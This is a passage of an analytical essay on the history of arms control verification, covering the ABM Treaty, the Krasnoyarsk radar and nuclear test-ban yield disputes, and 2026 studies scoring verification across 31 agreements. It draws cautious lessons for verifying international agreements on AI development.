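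The United States and the Soviet Union settled many smaller disputes over the ABM Treaty by consulting each other and writing agreed statements. Most American complaints in the treaty's first fifteen years concerned grey areas, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). In the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, the United States stayed in the treaty but declared in Geneva in 1988 that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported. It also considered declaring a material breach, which would have let it abandon the treaty legally. The threat to withhold new agreements mattered because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted a treaty to reduce long-range missiles.

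This record gives some support to graduated responses, but waiting carried little risk in these cases, because one large test or one badly placed radar could not upset the nuclear balance. The Krasnoyarsk dispute took six years from accusation to admission, twice as long as the whole pause in Gan's example.

An agreement can also collapse without any dispute over cheating. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in 1958, in a moratorium that held for nearly three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and by the end of 1962 the two countries had carried out more than 200 tests. Accurate verification would not have prevented the collapse, because the Soviet Union made no attempt to hide its tests.

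### How domestic politics moved the threshold

The Nixon and Ford administrations thought yield estimates with a factor-of-two uncertainty were accurate enough to verify the 150-kiloton limit. Reagan's officials thought the same accuracy was inadequate and told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency was asked why the administration considered violations likely. He treated the weakness of the verification method as evidence of guilt, answering that the administration could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

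Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations, which opposed further limits on testing, used doubts about verification to delay them. The White House complained that seismologists had no data from inside the Soviet Union, but in 1987 it rejected a proposal from members of Congress to install 12 seismic stations there. It promoted the cable method, which requires preparation at a known test site and so cannot detect secret tests. If van der Vink and Paine are right, the false alarm was more an excuse for delay than a cause of it, and better evidence alone would not have produced a wider ban.

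Politics also limited what Kennedy could accept. Some officials under Eisenhower had been willing to settle for an imperfect system that would discourage cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate demanded an ironclad one. By 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing however good the inspections were, and their opposition could have defeated a treaty in the Senate. So the ban might have failed even if Khrushchev had accepted five inspections. Corden recounts that the Senate rejected a later comprehensive test ban in 1999, partly because of fears that some cheating would go undetected.

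Accusations were also useful in other domestic arguments. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*, the Krasnoyarsk radar helped Reagan's supporters argue for American missile defences. The Soviets lost face by admitting the violation. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Shevardnadze presented the admission to his own critics as a gain, because it gave Moscow the right to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England that it considered illegal.

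A treaty can specify how inspectors should weigh evidence, but elected politicians will still decide what to do about it. It might help to agree on the threshold of evidence before anyone knows which country could be accused under it. The seismic dispute shows that negotiators would also have to agree on the technical corrections used to calculate the estimates. The original treaty provided for each side to give the other the true yields of two tests from each testing area, which would have reduced the bias. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and it did not take place until 1988.

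### Verification in 31 agreements

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, examined 31 agreements from an Uppsala University database to see whether governments generally demand stronger verification for more dangerous weapons, which individual cases cannot show. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access had the most weight (2.0 each), followed by whether inspections were automatic and how many phases of a weapon's life they covered (1.5 each). The independence of the inspectors and provisions for satellites and other national monitoring had less weight.

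Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions:

| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear arms) | 58.7 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
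| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other. The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation well, because its inspections applied only to Iran. Technology may also explain part of the pattern. As War on the Rocks points out, a missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and triggered inspections to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data.

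*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts who inspected under 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more states, the parties did so under 53 per cent of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspected under 26 per cent, and an existing outside body under 21 per cent. Such bodies handled only about a fifth of all mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 for challenging a suspected violator. They also tended to have access to wider areas, while states that inspected each other looked more closely at particular items.

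The team recommends that governments oversee AI laboratories under bilateral agreements for now, while states prepare an international inspectorate. The figure for challenge inspections offers some support for having neutral inspectors investigate accusations, although it is based on only 13 cases.

Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and both describe what treaties provide for, not how well those provisions worked. The verification score does not measure the chance of detecting a violation or of falsely accusing a compliant state, and it depends on weights that users of the team's online tool can change.

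### What the record leaves out

These data leave out agreements that governments never signed, so they favour weapons that were easy to check and rivals who could tolerate inspectors. A comprehensive test ban with five inspections a year would have been informative, but governments could not agree on how to verify one. Coe and Vaynman's explanation, that inspections can reveal too much, partly concerns why such treaties are missing. Even successful agreements can end. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) observes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arms had expired by April 2026 with nothing to replace it.

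The historical record also leaves out successful cheating, because a violation that nobody has exposed looks like compliance. Historians know about the Soviet biological programme because scientists defected and the Soviet state collapsed. Some alarms remain unresolved. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion, and O'Neill describes arguments for and against a secret test there.

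Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but those systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If a system had faced three attempts and caught all three, its true detection probability could still be as low as 37 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A lack of attempts is also hard to interpret, because states may have been deterred or may never have wanted to cheat.

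The comparison with AI is also imperfect because American and Soviet officials mostly argued about physical objects and events, such as a radar or a tremor, whereas AI inspectors have to establish what chips are computing. In addition, a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests stays equally strict over time, while a limit on the size of a training run becomes looser as algorithms improve, because developers can train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

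Seismic evidence was also easier to keep. Seismologists could return to their recordings of a Soviet test years later and apply a better correction. AI inspectors could do the same only if someone had stored detailed records of the chips' work. According to War on the Rocks, a government has to consider what a rival might learn from such records with future AI systems. The government may therefore insist that inspectors delete data that could later prove it had complied.
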